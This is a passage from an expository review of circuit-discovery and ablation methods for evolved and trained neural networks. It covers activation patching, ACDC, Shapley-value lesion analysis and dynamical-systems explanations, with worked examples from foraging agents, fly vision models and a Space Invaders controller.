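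Transfer entropy can also fail to detect feedback. If Z combines input from Y with its own previous state by XOR, transfer entropy attributes the entire bit to Y and none to Z's own past. An analyst could therefore delete a self-connection that the network needs for memory.

To see how much such logic matters in practice, Tehrani-Saleh and Adami removed each gate in turn and classed it as essential if its removal lowered fitness. From the logic of the essential gates, they calculated that transfer entropy could capture at most 3.31 bits per network in motion detection and would misestimate at least 1.33 bits. In sound localization, it could capture at most 3.95 bits and would misestimate at least 2.39 bits. The method's reliability therefore depends on the task, and an analyst has no obvious way to know in advance which kind of logic a network has evolved.

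False connections also arise for other reasons. If unit A drives unit B after one step and unit C after two, B's past helps to predict C even though no connection runs between them. Tehrani-Saleh and Adami also found arrows that pointed backwards, which they attribute to periodic signals that happen to line up. In a closed loop, a motor neuron may influence a sensor's next reading by moving the body, so its activity helps to predict that reading even though no connection in the network carries the influence.

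CTRNNs differ from Markov Brains in ways that make automatic circuit selection easier in one respect and harder in another. Each neuron sums its weighted inputs, so a single neuron can't compute the XOR of two inputs in one step, although several neurons together can. However, a neuron's state changes slowly, so its own recent past already predicts its next value well, and other neurons' activity adds little to that prediction.

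### Selection by intervention

*Activation patching* tests a component's influence directly by transferring its activity from one run of a network to another. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, demonstrate it on a transformer that classifies sounds. They ran the network on a recording of a vacuum cleaner and stored its activations. Then they ran it on a recording of rain, replacing the output of one component in the first layer with the stored value. The score for "vacuum cleaner" rose from 0.002 to 7.753, and the network's answer changed. Replacing the corresponding component in either of the next two layers also changed the answer. A successful patch shows that information that can change the answer passes through the component, but the same information may pass through several components in sequence.

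In 2023, Conmy and colleagues automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery). It treats the network as a graph of components joined by edges, and removes edges greedily:

1. Start with all edges in place and visit the components in order from the output back to the input.
2. For each edge into the current component, replace the signal it carries with the signal from a different input.
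3. Measure how much further this moves the output distribution from that of the full network, using a standard distance called the KL divergence.
4. If the distance grows by less than a threshold τ, remove the edge permanently. Otherwise, restore it.

A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit. The threshold limits how much each removal can increase the distance, but not the total increase. With τ = 0.01, the algorithm could remove 100 edges that each add 0.009 and end up with a distance of 0.9.

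When two parallel circuits back each other up, as in Wang and colleagues' example, ACDC's greedy search deletes the first without loss of performance and then has to keep the second, so the search order determines which one remains. A method that tests each edge separately in the full network may instead discard both.

ACDC needs a separate run for every edge it tests, which is expensive in a language model. *Attribution patching* estimates the effects of all the patches at once from the gradient of the output measure M:

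ΔM ≈ ∂M/∂f · (f(x̃) − f(x))

Here f(x) is a component's activation on the original input and f(x̃) is its activation on the other input. The gradient ∂M/∂f is the rate at which M changes when the activation changes slightly. Cirillo and colleagues explain that the whole calculation takes two forward runs of the network and one backward pass. *Edge attribution patching* applies the same approximation to the signals on individual edges, and the analyst keeps the edges with the largest estimated effects.

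The estimate assumes that the output responds to a large change in proportion to its response to a small one. This assumption can be badly wrong for a neuron near the limit of its range. For example, a CTRNN neuron whose state plus bias is 5 has an output of σ(5) = 0.993, where the slope is only 0.0066. If an ablation lowers the state by 6, the output falls by 0.72, but the linear estimate of the fall is 0.04. *Integrated gradients* reduces this error by averaging the gradient over many intermediate points between the original value and the replacement.

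Gradient-based methods fail completely on some evolved networks. In the Sussex controllers C1 and C2, a small change to a unit's input almost always leaves its all-or-nothing veto unchanged, so the gradient through the veto threshold is zero. In C1, attribution patching would therefore assign zero attribution to the signal from unit 6, even though that signal triggers the veto in unit 2 that controls the robot's approach.

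The approximation is mostly unnecessary for small networks. A fully connected CTRNN with ten neurons has 100 connections, including self-connections, and 4,950 pairs of connections. Ablating each connection and each pair, with eight trials per test, takes 40,400 runs, fewer than the 48,000 the Sussex group used to evolve a single population. Testing pairs also reveals connections that can compensate for each other's loss, and methods based on the Shapley value extend the idea to larger groups.

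### Whether the selected circuits pass independent tests

A selection algorithm always returns a circuit, so the circuit needs a test that it wasn't optimized to pass. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi et al., 2024) proposes several statistical tests. One checks whether the circuit and the full model outperform each other about equally often. Another removes the circuit and checks whether the remaining network's output still depends statistically on the original output, which would suggest that the circuit had left something out. A third checks whether removing an edge from the circuit does more damage than removing a randomly added, irrelevant one. The paper also compares circuits with random circuits of the same size, a useful control because even an arbitrary subset of the network may recover some of the performance.

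Shi and colleagues applied the tests to six circuits from earlier research. The circuits that researchers had built into a model behaved as the ideal requires, but those discovered in trained transformers met the criteria only to varying degrees. Researchers found some of the transformer circuits through manual analysis, so the result doesn't measure the quality of automatic selection alone.

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) tested three automatic methods on networks whose algorithms were already known. All three could recover the correct circuit perfectly, but only when they used the same kind of ablation as the definition of the correct circuit. For example, an edge that carries the same positional signal on every input is unnecessary if the ablation substitutes a signal from another input, but may be essential if the ablation substitutes zero. The paper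 concludes that the best circuit is undefined until someone specifies the ablation method and the metric. The perfect recovery is encouraging, but these networks have simple algorithms and clean structure, and an evolved controller probably has neither.

*FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) provides more relevant evidence from a large recurrent network, flyvis, which models the fruit fly's motion-vision system. Its wiring follows the fly's real wiring diagram, and gradient descent trained its free parameters to estimate motion in video. The model has about 45,000 neurons of 64 types, but all connections from one type to another share one adjustable strength. This leaves 604 classes of connection, few enough to test individually.

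Dhawan ablated each class in ten trained versions of the model and measured the change in two responses to moving patterns. He then compared these changes with the estimates from edge attribution patching. When both used the same substitute for the missing signal, the rank correlation averaged 0.87, where 1 would mean identical order, and about 13 of the 20 most important connections appeared in the method's top 20. When the estimates assumed a substitute of zero and the ablations used average signals, the correlation fell to 0.13, although about 10 of the top 20 still matched. The method could find many important connections under either condition, but its estimates of how much they mattered were valid only for one kind of ablation.

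Integrated gradients did worse than the simpler method on this comparison, with correlations of 0.57 and 0.39 for the two responses. Its intermediate points scale all 604 connection strengths together, whereas the ablations changed one at a time. This may explain the result, because the method averages over points where most of the network is barely working.

Even a perfect ranking of individual connections did not produce a small circuit. Dhawan kept the top-ranked connections, set all others to zero, and tested the resulting circuit on eight video clips. A clip counted as reproduced if the circuit's response was within 45 degrees of the full model's in direction and within a factor of two in strength, and activity stayed bounded. To reproduce six of the eight clips, the circuit needed a median of 320 of the 604 connection classes when he ranked them by their measured effects, and all 604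 when he ranked them by edge attribution patching.

The likely reason is context distortion, since Dhawan measured each effect with the other 603 connection classes in place. Connections that matter only in combination also rank too low. A circuit can therefore fail even when the scores for its individual parts are accurate.

Dhawan also tried a greedy search that added one connection at a time. With the other connections set to zero, it found no sufficient circuit of up to 60 connections in any of the ten models. The search seemed to do far better when the removed connections supplied their average signal from the same clip, succeeding in 16 of 20 cases with a median of 4.5 connections. But only 3 of those 16 circuits contained any path from the light sensors to the output. The average signals already carried information about the clip, and the search had found connections that could use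 it. An automatic method will use any such leak that improves its score, so it is worth checking that a selected circuit connects input to output.

The direction of the search can matter too. Dhawan separately tested whether the fly's motion-detecting cells kept their preferred directions when only part of the network was active. Starting from a shared core of 184 connections, adding whole cell types met the criterion in six of ten models. He then pruned the added connections in those six models, leaving between 13 and 31 in each. A forward search that added single connections had failed in all ten models, although it could add up to 60. The score rose only when another type of motion cell passed the test, so adding the first connections of a useful pathway did not raise it.

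These circuits were also less faithful than their scores suggested, because the criterion measured direction preference but not response strength. When Dhawan also required response strength to stay within a factor of two, only two of the six successful sets of cell types still passed.

### One circuit or a different one at each moment

Circuit discovery for transformers assumes that signals never return to the same node. Recurrent networks violate this assumption, but an analyst can *unroll* one by drawing a separate copy of every neuron at each time step. A connection from neuron j to neuron i then becomes a series of edges, from j at step 1 to i at step 2, from j at step 2 to i at step 3, and so on. The unrolled graph has no loops, and T updates give T copies of every connection.

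The analyst now has to decide whether to keep or delete all the copies of a connection together, or to choose separately at each time step. Using the same *mask* (a list of what to keep) throughout corresponds to a reduced wiring diagram of the kind the Sussex group drew. Using a separate mask for each time step can represent a connection that matters while a stimulus is present but not during the delay that follows.

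This freedom greatly enlarges the search. The three-neuron networks that Candadai and Izquierdo evolved have nine possible connections among their neurons, counting self-connections, and run for about 1,000 steps. A single fixed mask allows 2⁹ = 512 possible circuits, few enough for a computer to test them all. Using a separate mask for each step allows about 2⁹⁰⁰⁰ sequences of masks, and using one for each of five time windows allows 2⁴⁵, or about 35 trillion. Most of these sequences have no simple interpretation, and a search over so many is more likely to find one that matches the outputs by chance.

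A fixed mask describes a smaller network that someone could build and run, whereas a changing mask describes which connections mattered during a particular period. Running a changing mask as a network requires an external schedule that switches connections on and off, and this schedule may supply some of the timing that the full network has to generate. For example, if a circuit for the comparison task opens the connection from the stimulus memory exactly when the probe arrives, the schedule controls when the memory is used, which the full network has to do itself.

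Gradient scores for a fixed mask can hide effects that change over time. To first order, the effect of removing a connection for the whole run is the sum of the effects of removing its copy at each time step. If a connection raises the final output by 0.4 through its early activity and lowers it by 0.4 through its later activity, its total score is zero. Scoring the copies separately would reveal both effects.

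Long delays create another difficulty, especially in networks that store information in attractors. Near a stable state, a small disturbance may shrink by 1 per cent at every step. After 1,000 steps, only about 0.004 per cent of it remains, so judged by the gradient, the early activity seems barely to matter. Yet a larger disturbance could push the network into another stable state and change the answer. Ablation can detect this if the substitute value is far enough from the original to cause the switch.

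### Time-resolved circuit discovery

*Time-Resolved Circuit Discovery in RNNs via Windowed Causal Interventions and Local Linearization* (2025) addresses the timing problem by combining ablations in limited time windows with a linear approximation of the network at each moment. *MechInterp for Recurrent Computation* (2026) extends this method. Both papers study artificial recurrent networks used as models of the brain. The networks that perform the more realistic tasks are trained rather than evolved.

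A windowed ablation removes a neuron's influence for only part of a run. Repeating this with different windows shows when the task depends on the neuron. Suppose that, in the comparison task, silencing a neuron during the delay harms performance but silencing it while the cue is present does not. The neuron may then help store the cue but not be needed to receive it. Ablating it for the whole run would show only that it matters at some point.

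The second part of the method estimates how the remaining neurons influence one another. If hₜ is the vector of all the neurons' states and the network updates it by hₜ₊₁ = F(hₜ, xₜ), with xₜ the input, the *Jacobian* is the matrix

Jₜ = ∂hₜ₊₁/∂hₜ

The Jacobian's entry in row i and column j is the rate at which neuron i's next state changes with neuron j's current state. Multiplying the Jacobians of successive steps gives the influence of neuron j on neuron i over those steps, including influence that passes through other neurons.

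For a CTRNN simulated in steps of length Δt, the entry for two different neurons is

Jᵢⱼ = (Δt/τᵢ) wᵢⱼ σ′(yⱼ + θⱼ)

The entry for a neuron's influence on itself has an additional term, 1 − Δt/τᵢ, for the decay of its own state. A wiring diagram can mislead because it shows the constant weight wᵢⱼ but not the slope σ′, which depends on the current activity of neuron j. A connection with weight 8 has an effective strength of 8 × 0.25 = 2 when neuron j is in the middle of its range. When neuron j's output reaches 0.99, the slope is about 0.01 and the effective strength falls to 0.08. The connection still delivers a steady signal, but small changes in neuron j have little effect on the neuron receiving it.

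This last distinction limits what a Jacobian can reveal. A saturated neuron may keep its target in the right range through constant output, much as the constant motor nodes in the GasNet controller keep both wheels driving forward. Its effective connection in the Jacobian is almost zero, yet ablating it would ruin the behaviour. Windowed ablations can show that such a neuron matters, and the Jacobians can then show how changes in activity spread around it, so each part of the method partly makes up for the other's weaknesses.

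The 2025 paper checks the method on two synthetic tasks with known mechanisms:

- **Ring attractor:** The neurons form a ring, and a bump of activity marks a position on it. The method recovered the neurons responsible when the bump stayed still, travelled around the ring or jumped to a new place.
- **Hidden-state inference:** The network has to infer which hidden state is producing a sequence of observations. The discovered circuits matched the full network's decoding performance and remained robust under noise.

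The first check is stronger evidence about mechanism because it compares the selected neurons with a known answer. Matching performance on the second task is evidence only that the selected neurons are sufficient. *MechInterp for Recurrent Computation* reports that its version recovers the working circuits in synthetic tasks with high precision and is more robust than selection based on correlations. Precision usually means the proportion of selected parts that belong to the mechanism, so it doesn't measure how many parts the selection missed.

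The 2025 paper then applies the method to trained networks whose neurons are each either excitatory or inhibitory, a constraint known as Dale's law. The networks had to remember a value and switch it on cue, and the correct response depended on context. The method found separate circuits for holding the memory, switching it and responding to context. Recurrent excitation dominated the memory circuits, while the switching circuits recruited inhibitory neurons during transitions. When the context changed, the memory circuit stayed stable and a separate gating circuit reorganized. A fixed wiring diagram would have shown all these connections at once, without the difference in timing.

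The 2026 paper applies the method to more biologically realistic networks, which have anatomical constraints and are trained on the Allen Institute's Visual Behavior dataset. It finds that VIP neurons, a class of inhibitory cell, help to process unexpected stimuli. The experiments suggest that the timing of VIP activity drives the formation of a prediction error, the difference between the network's predicted and actual input. Nobody knows the correct circuit for these networks in advance, so confidence in this finding depends on how reliable the method is in simpler cases.

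Windowed ablations also have a weakness, because the network can repair the damage after the window closes. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) studied transformers that pass their internal state repeatedly through the same layers, and removed the direction of the state that represented a single concept. In a model called Ouro, removing it only in the second loop had no effect on the answers, because later loops reconstructed the missing information. Removing ten directions instead of one left the next loop unable to rebuild everything.

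Timing mattered differently in Huginn, another looped model, where removing one concept in only the last window left 17 of 28 answers intact, as many as removing it in every window. An analyst who tested only an early window in Ouro might have concluded that the concept was irrelevant at that stage, when the model could recover from losing it. Attractors could allow the same recovery in an evolved CTRNN by drawing the activity back to its earlier course. Testing several window lengths and ablating several neurons together would help distinguish an unused neuron from one whose loss the network can compensate for.

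Applying the method to an evolved robot controller would require one more change, because the Jacobian of the network alone leaves out how motor output moves the robot and so alters what it senses next. In a simulation, the analyst can include this effect in the Jacobian by adding the robot's position and orientation to the state vector h.

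## The case for joint contributions: ablating many parts together

Ablating a single part shows how much a network depends on it while every other part is intact. This can mislead when parts can substitute for each other. Suppose a network has three parts, A, B and C, and scores 1 if C and at least one of A and B are present, and 0 otherwise. Ablating A or B alone leaves the score at 1, because the other does the same job, while ablating C lowers it to 0. The single-ablation scores, which measure these drops, are therefore 0 for A, 0 for B and 1 for C. An analyst who deletes every part with a single-ablation score of 0 keeps only C, which cannot do the task alone.

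Eytan Ruppin, Alon Keinan, Ranit Aharonov-Barki and their colleagues concluded from cases like this that a part's contribution depends on which other parts are present, and that researchers therefore have to infer contributions from many experiments that each ablate several parts at once. The group developed its methods largely on evolved recurrent networks, so its results apply to such networks more directly than evidence from transformers does.

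### Foraging agents with a command neuron

*Emergence of Memory-Driven Command Neurons in Evolved Artificial Agents* (Aharonov-Barki, Beker and Ruppin, 2001) describes the kind of agent the group studied. Each agent lived on a grid enclosed by walls. Poison was scattered over the whole grid, but food was only in a zone in the south-western corner. The agent could sense its own cell and the three cells ahead, but these sensors did not distinguish food from poison. A smell sensor could tell them apart, but only for an item directly under the agent. Some agents also had a sensor for their position. At each of 150 time steps, an agent could move forward, turn by 90 degrees or stop to eat. Its fitness was the amount of food it had eaten minus the amount of poison, divided by the amount of food available.

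The controllers were fully recurrent networks of 15 to 50 neurons, each either on or off. They evolved in populations of 100 for 10,000 to 30,000 generations. Successful agents alternated between exploring (moving in straight lines and ignoring anything to the side) and grazing (turning to examine nearby items and staying within a small area). In every successful network, one neuron switched the agent between these two behaviors. Holding this *command neuron* on made the agent explore, and holding it off made the agent graze, regardless of the agent's location.

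Aharonov-Barki, Beker and Ruppin ran the kind of test that the early Sussex reports on C1 and C2 lack, on one agent with an unusually simple network. They first fixed each interneuron (a neuron that is neither an input nor an output) at its average activity, one at a time. Only fixing the command neuron changed fitness significantly. But the other interneurons could have been compensating for each other, so they then fixed all of them at once. Fitness still did not fall significantly, which justified a reduced diagram containing the inputs, the outputs, the command neuron and a single constant bias.

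This is good evidence that a small circuit can suffice in an evolved recurrent network, but it does not show that the other interneurons had no effect, since their constant outputs set the bias of the remaining neurons. The agent was a favourable case, and Aharonov-Barki and colleagues warn that other successful networks may be far more complex.

### Fitting contributions to the results of many ablations

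In 2000, Aharonov-Barki, Meilijson and Ruppin, in *Who Does What*, introduced the *performance prediction algorithm*. It starts from a set of experiments, each of which ablates some combination of neurons and measures the result. A list m records the combination, with mᵢ = 1 if neuron i was intact and 0 if it was not, and pₘ is the resulting performance as a fraction of the full network's. The algorithm looks for a contribution cᵢ for each neuron and a single function f that together minimise

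E = (1/2ᴺ) Σₘ [f(c₁m₁ + … + c_N m_N) − pₘ]²

N is the number of neurons. The absolute values of the contributions must sum to 1, and f must never decrease as its input rises. The predicted performance is f applied to the total contribution of the intact neurons. Because f can be flat in some places and steep in others, the algorithm can represent a network that tolerates some damage and then fails suddenly.

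The formula averages over all 2ᴺ combinations, but in practice the algorithm fits a small sample of them. It starts with random contributions. It then fits the best curve f to them, holds f fixed while it adjusts the contributions, and repeats these two steps until the error stops falling.

Aharonov-Barki, Meilijson and Ruppin first tried the new algorithm on a ten-neuron network that they had built by hand to contain redundancy, feedback and one neuron whose response depended on two others. Correlating each neuron's activity with performance gave a high score to neuron 9, which had no effect on performance. Single ablations missed neurons 4 to 6, which were redundant. The algorithm avoided both errors after fitting 64 of the 1,024 possible combinations of intact and ablated neurons. On 230 test combinations, its predictions had a correlation of 0.9978 with the true performance and a mean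 error of 0.0007.

On three evolved foraging controllers, the correlations over 100 test combinations were 0.9999, 0.9922 and 0.9967. The command neuron received a high contribution in all three. The motor neurons received substantial contributions in the two controllers whose memory depended on feedback from them, and almost none in the third, which did not use that feedback. (For motor neurons, the ablation cut only their signals to the rest of the network, so the agent could still move.) These results match what the group already knew from other studies of the controllers. The correlations may slightly overstate the method's accuracy, because the test set included heavily damaged networks, whose failure is easy to predict.

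Aharonov-Barki and colleagues also use the contributions to measure how far one neuron dominates a task. They divide the standard deviation of the contributions by its maximum possible value, √((N − 1)/N²). The measure is 0 if all neurons contribute equally and 1 if a single neuron does everything. The three controllers scored 0.56, 0.35 and 0.47, so even in networks with a command neuron, other neurons contribute to the task.

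Three years later, *Localization of Function via Lesion Analysis* (Aharonov-Barki, Segev and colleagues, 2003) presented *functional contribution analysis*, which likewise chooses the contributions that best predict the effects of multiple ablations. On the controllers of evolved agents, the method's predictions were significantly better than those based on single ablations. The difference can be large. In the network of A, B and C, adding up the single-ablation effects predicts that removing A and B together does no harm, when it actually destroys performance. The 2003 analysis also scored individual connections and used the scores to pick out the main functional backbone of the network, which amounts to selecting a circuit by joint contributions.

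However, different sets of contributions can predict the results equally well. For A, B and C, contributions of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5 allow perfect predictions if f jumps from 0 to 1 between 0.5 and 0.75. Contributions of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 also allow them if f jumps between 0.6 and 0.8. We therefore cannot tell from the data alone whether C contributes 50 or 60 per cent.

A single rising curve also cannot represent two parts that cancel each other, such as two constant signals of equal size and opposite sign. Removing either one may ruin performance, while removing both restores it. Restoring one part then helps if the other is present and hurts if it is absent, which the 2000 model does not allow.

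### Averaging over every order of assembly

The *Shapley value* avoids both problems. The game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to share a joint payoff among players according to what each one adds. In *Fair attribution of functional contribution in artificial and biological networks* (2004), Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues treated the parts of a network as the players and its performance as the payoff, a method they called *multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis*.

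Imagine assembling the network one part at a time in some order and noting how much performance changes when part i arrives. The Shapley value γᵢ is the average of this change over all possible orders:

γᵢ = (1/n!) Σ_R [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of parts, R is one of the n! orders, S is the set of parts that come before i in that order, and v(S) is the performance of the network with only the parts in S intact. With A, B and C there are six orders:

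| Order of assembly | Part whose arrival raises the score from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | C |
| A, C, B | C |
| B, A, C | C |
| B, C, A | C |
| C, A, B | A |
| C, B, A | B |

C makes the difference in four of the six orders, and A and B in one each. Their Shapley values are therefore 1/6 for A, 1/6 for B and 2/3 for C. Interchangeable parts receive equal values, and a part that never changes the score receives zero. The values sum to the full network's score minus the score with every part ablated, which is also the denominator of the recovered share. The Shapley value is the only assignment that has all these properties and for which the values for the sum of two scores equal the sum of the values for each. Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues (2005), in *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments*, give this uniqueness as a reason to prefer the Shapley value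 to methods that minimise prediction error.

The circuit {A, C} is faithful and, judged on its own, minimal, but it is incomplete in the same way as either of Wang and colleagues' two parallel circuits. Ablating A breaks the circuit but not the full network, because B takes over. A and B have equal Shapley values, which shows that B matters as much as A even though the circuit omits it.

Shapley values are a poor guide to which parts to keep, though. If ten interchangeable parts could do A's job instead of two, each would have a value of 1/110, or less than 1 per cent, and C would have 10/11. Deleting everything below 1 per cent would again leave only C. Each part's value falls as the number of backups grows, even though the network needs at least one of them.

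The cost also grows quickly. A network with 51 parts has more than two quadrillion subsets, far too many to run. Two shortcuts are available:

- **Sampling orders:** The analyst averages over randomly chosen orders of assembly. In the example, an estimate of A's value from 1,000 orders would typically be off by about 0.012, compared with a true value of 0.167.
- **Predicting the missing results:** The analyst runs some of the ablations, fits a statistical model to them and calculates Shapley values from its predictions. Kaufman and colleagues did this for eight pairs of sensory neurons in *C. elegans*, using published experiments that covered 31 of the 256 possible combinations. When they left out each experiment in turn and predicted it from the rest, the model explained 65 to 80 per cent of the variance. They argue that the Shapley values should be more accurate than the individual predictions,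 since errors tend to cancel in the average, but this assumes that the predictions have no systematic bias.

*Axiomatic scalable neurocontroller analysis via the Shapley value* (2006) introduced variants for larger networks and applied them to foraging controllers with up to 100 elements. In *Neural processing of counting*, Saggie-Wexler, Keinan and Ruppin used the method on evolved networks of spiking neurons. Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) applied it to trained networks as large as the language model Mixtral-8×7B, and calculated contributions to each element of the output separately.

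### A self-connection that mattered more than its neuron

Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) give an especially clear comparison of single and multiple ablations in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*. Their network played the arcade game Space Invaders. Its weights and wiring came from NEAT, an evolutionary algorithm that can add and remove neurons and connections, although they call this process training. A separate network trained by gradient descent compressed the screen images, and they did not ablate it. The evolved controller had 19 neurons and 51 active connections, some of them recurrent. It scored 337 points on average, compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for a human, so it had learned the game only partly.

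Fakhar and Hilgetag first ablated each neuron and each connection one at a time. They then estimated Shapley values from 1,000 random orders, which required about 70,000 combinations of ablations, each tested over 16 games, or more than a million games in total.

In the single ablations, removing neuron 0 with all 11 of its connections had no noticeable effect, but removing only its self-connection did more damage than removing any other connection. The Shapley analysis ranked neuron 0 as the most important neuron and its self-connection as the most important connection. The connection from input neuron −4 to neuron 0 had seemed unimportant when ablated alone, but it received a large negative Shapley value.

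Activity recordings and the wiring explain the pattern. Neuron 0 is the output for "no action". Input −4 excites it, and the self-connection, which is inhibitory, keeps it from winning the competition with the other outputs:

| Input from −4 | Self-connection | Result |
|---|---|---|
| intact | intact | plays normally |
| removed | intact | plays normally |
| intact | removed | mostly chooses "no action" |
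| removed | removed | plays normally |

The last row is a *paradoxical lesion effect*, in which a second ablation repairs the damage from the first. Neuroscientists have known of such effects since the 1960s from experiments on cats. Here, evolution added a connection that cancels the troublesome input instead of removing that input. The extra connection persisted even though Fakhar and Hilgetag had set the probability of removing a connection slightly above that of adding one.

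If we compute Shapley values for only these two connections, leaving everything else intact and scoring normal play as 1 and freezing as 0, the self-connection gets +1/2 and the input from −4 gets −1/2. These sum to zero, so an analyst could delete both connections and get a smaller network that plays just as well, even though one of them ranks as the most important. The smaller network would be faithful in its score but would leave out the mechanism that keeps the full network from freezing.

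Fakhar and Hilgetag attribute neuron 0's importance to its self-connection. But ablating the neuron always removes its input from −4 as well, and losing both connections does no harm when the rest of the network is intact. For neuron 0 to rank first, removing it must do damage when some other neurons are already missing, and the explanation based on these two connections does not cover those cases.

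This points to a general difficulty with averaging over orders of assembly. Each connection is equally likely to come at any position, so with 51 connections, only 1 in 51 comparisons is made in an otherwise intact network. In most of the others, the network is badly damaged. Someone who wants to know how the intact network plays can reasonably object that a Shapley value mostly describes different networks. Defenders can reply that comparisons in the intact network alone cannot reveal a backup, and that a single ablation also creates a different network. The two sides disagree partly about what the explanation is for.

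Checking one kind of single-ablation evidence against another does not help much. Fakhar and Hilgetag measured how much each single ablation changed the correlations between neurons' activities. The ablations that changed these correlations most also hurt performance most, but the size of the change was unrelated to the Shapley values. The two single-ablation methods therefore agreed with each other but failed to detect the same interaction.

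### Compensation without a spare part

Part B in the three-part example is an existing duplicate. A recurrent network can also compensate for the loss of a part that has no duplicate, because the activity of the remaining neurons changes. *Optimal compensation for neuron loss* (Barrett, Denève and Machens, 2016) shows how this works in models of brain circuits where excitation and inhibition closely balance each other. Losing some neurons disturbs this balance, and the network's own dynamics restore it at once by changing the activity of the rest, without any change in connections. This compensation fails when too many neurons are lost for the balance to be restored.

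A simple calculation shows how much damage such feedback can hide. Suppose n neurons jointly represent a signal x, and each neuron's activity settles at g times the difference between x and the neurons' total activity. The total is then

total activity = x · ng/(1 + ng)

With ten neurons and g = 10, the total is 99 per cent of x. If we remove five neurons, the total falls only to 98 per cent, because each remaining neuron nearly doubles its activity. A single neuron would still represent 91 per cent. Ablating any one of the ten would suggest that it contributes almost nothing, although each provides a tenth of the total when all are present.

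*Learning to represent signals spike by spike* describes a similar effect in simulated spiking networks. It predicts that when several neurons that respond to similar stimuli suddenly die, some of the remaining neurons immediately respond more strongly and to a wider range of stimuli. This first response requires no learning, though learning can repair more of the damage later. These networks were designed or trained to balance excitation and inhibition, and an evolved controller may not have this property. Recording the controller's other neurons during an ablation would show whether their activity shifts in the direction that offsets the loss.

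Joint ablations detect both duplicates and compensation, because performance falls once too few neurons remain, but they do not show which of the two is present. The Shapley value depends only on the performance of each combination of parts, so in the three-part example, B has a value of 1/6 whether it is always active alongside A or stays silent until A fails. An explanation of how the network normally works would have to treat these cases differently, and recording B's activity would distinguish them.

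### From contributions to a mechanism

The main objection to this approach is that ranking parts by their contributions does not explain how they work. C's value would be 2/3 whether C stored a memory, compared two inputs or simply passed signals to the motors. Fakhar and Hilgetag accept this. In their view, a Shapley value measures how much a part contributes to the underlying process, but does not show what the part computes, and is useful for identifying which parts are worth studying.

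Part of the reply is that the same ablations can also measure how parts interact. Kaufman and colleagues define the interaction between parts i and j as

Iᵢⱼ = γ₍ᵢⱼ₎ − γ(i, with j ablated) − γ(j, with i ablated)

The first term is the Shapley value of i and j treated as one part. A positive result means that the pair contributes more together than its members do separately, and a negative one means that their functions overlap. For A and B, the interaction is 1/2 − 1/2 − 1/2 = −1/2, so they are redundant. For A and C, it is 1 − 0 − 1/2 = +1/2, because A is useless without C. The interaction between B and C is also +1/2. The network needs C together with either A or B, and these three numbers show this much better than the ranking does.

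It is also possible to write the performance exactly as a sum over groups of parts. If A, B and C each stand for 1 when present and 0 when absent, the example becomes

performance = AC + BC − ABC

Kaufman and colleagues calculate such a formula and drop its smaller terms to make it readable. In the shortened formula for a yeast DNA-repair system with five genes, one gene, RAD18, multiplied everything else, so the others contribute nothing without it. The full formula for n parts has 2ⁿ terms, more than half a million for a network of 19 neurons, so the shortened version is readable only if most terms are close to zero. The terms describe dependence rather than wiring, since two parts can share a term without being directly connected.

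Fakhar and Hilgetag calculated the interactions between all pairs of connections in the Space Invaders network, using 100 random orders instead of 1,000 to save time. The self-connection and the input from −4 had the strongest positive interaction, which showed them where to look. In this pair, one connection only cancels the harm done by the other, although a positive interaction normally suggests that two parts accomplish something together. They discovered the cancellation by examining the neurons' activity and finding out what output 0 does in the game.

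A unit's contribution can also vary during a run. In *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions*, Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues (2024) extended multiple ablations to measure each unit's contribution over time. This can show when a unit matters, but not what it computes.

In the foraging agents, a high contribution identifies the command neuron but does not explain how it works. Aharonov-Barki, Beker and Ruppin explained it by also studying its inputs and its behaviour over time. In agents without a position sensor, eating turns the neuron off, which starts a period of grazing. Fluctuating input from the other neurons eventually pushes it over its threshold, and a strong self-connection then keeps it on until the next meal. The neuron stays off for about five time steps on average, so it acts as a short-term memory of having eaten.

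They tested this explanation by replacing the neuron with a simple random rule that switches off after the agent eats, then switches back on with one probability near a wall and another elsewhere. With the best values for the two probabilities, the agent had a fitness of 0.39, compared with 0.42 for the best evolved agent. The rule omits some of the variation in when the real neuron switches, which may explain the gap.

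## The case for dynamics as the unit of explanation

Aharonov-Barki, Beker and Ruppin could replace their command neuron with a simple rule because they knew how its state changed over time. Randall Beer, who has studied evolved CTRNNs since the early 1990s, is closely associated with the view that explanations should consist mainly of such facts. On this view, behaviour comes from the path the whole system takes through its possible states. Even a correct and complete list of the units involved may not show that path.

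### Why a wiring diagram can hide the behaviour

The *state space* of a network has one dimension for each neuron, so the whole network's activity at any moment is a single point in it. As the activity changes, the point traces a *trajectory*. A *fixed point* is a state that doesn't change while the input is constant. It is stable if the network returns to it after a small disturbance, and unstable if the network moves away. A *limit cycle* is a closed loop of states that the network repeats, as a network controlling walking might. Stable fixed points and stable limit cycles are both attractors.

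A single CTRNN neuron with a self-connection shows why these matter:

τ dy/dt = −y + wσ(y + θ) + S

Here w is the weight of the self-connection and S is the total input from everything else. If w = 2, θ = −1 and S = 0, the neuron has one fixed point, at y = 1, and always returns to it. If w = 6 and θ = −3, with S still 0, it has three fixed points, at about 0.4, 3 and 5.6. The outer two are stable, so the neuron can store one bit of information. A diagram would not show this difference, because each neuron would have the same excitatory arrow to itself.

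*Linearisation* shows which fixed points are stable. Close to a fixed point, a small displacement grows or shrinks at the rate (wσ′ − 1)/τ, where σ′ is the slope of the sigmoid at that point. At y = 3 the slope is 1/4, so the rate is +0.5/τ and the displacement grows. At the outer points the slope is about 0.066, so the rate is about −0.6/τ and the displacement shrinks. For a whole network, the same calculation gives a matrix, and the fixed point is stable if all its eigenvalues have negative real parts.

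### Dynamical modules in walking circuits

In *Evolution and Analysis of Model CPGs for Walking*, Beer, Chiel and Gallagher (1999) looked for general principles in evolved central pattern generators (CPGs), circuits that produce a rhythm such as the one that drives a leg. They evolved separate populations of three-, four- and five-neuron circuits and analysed the ten best from each.

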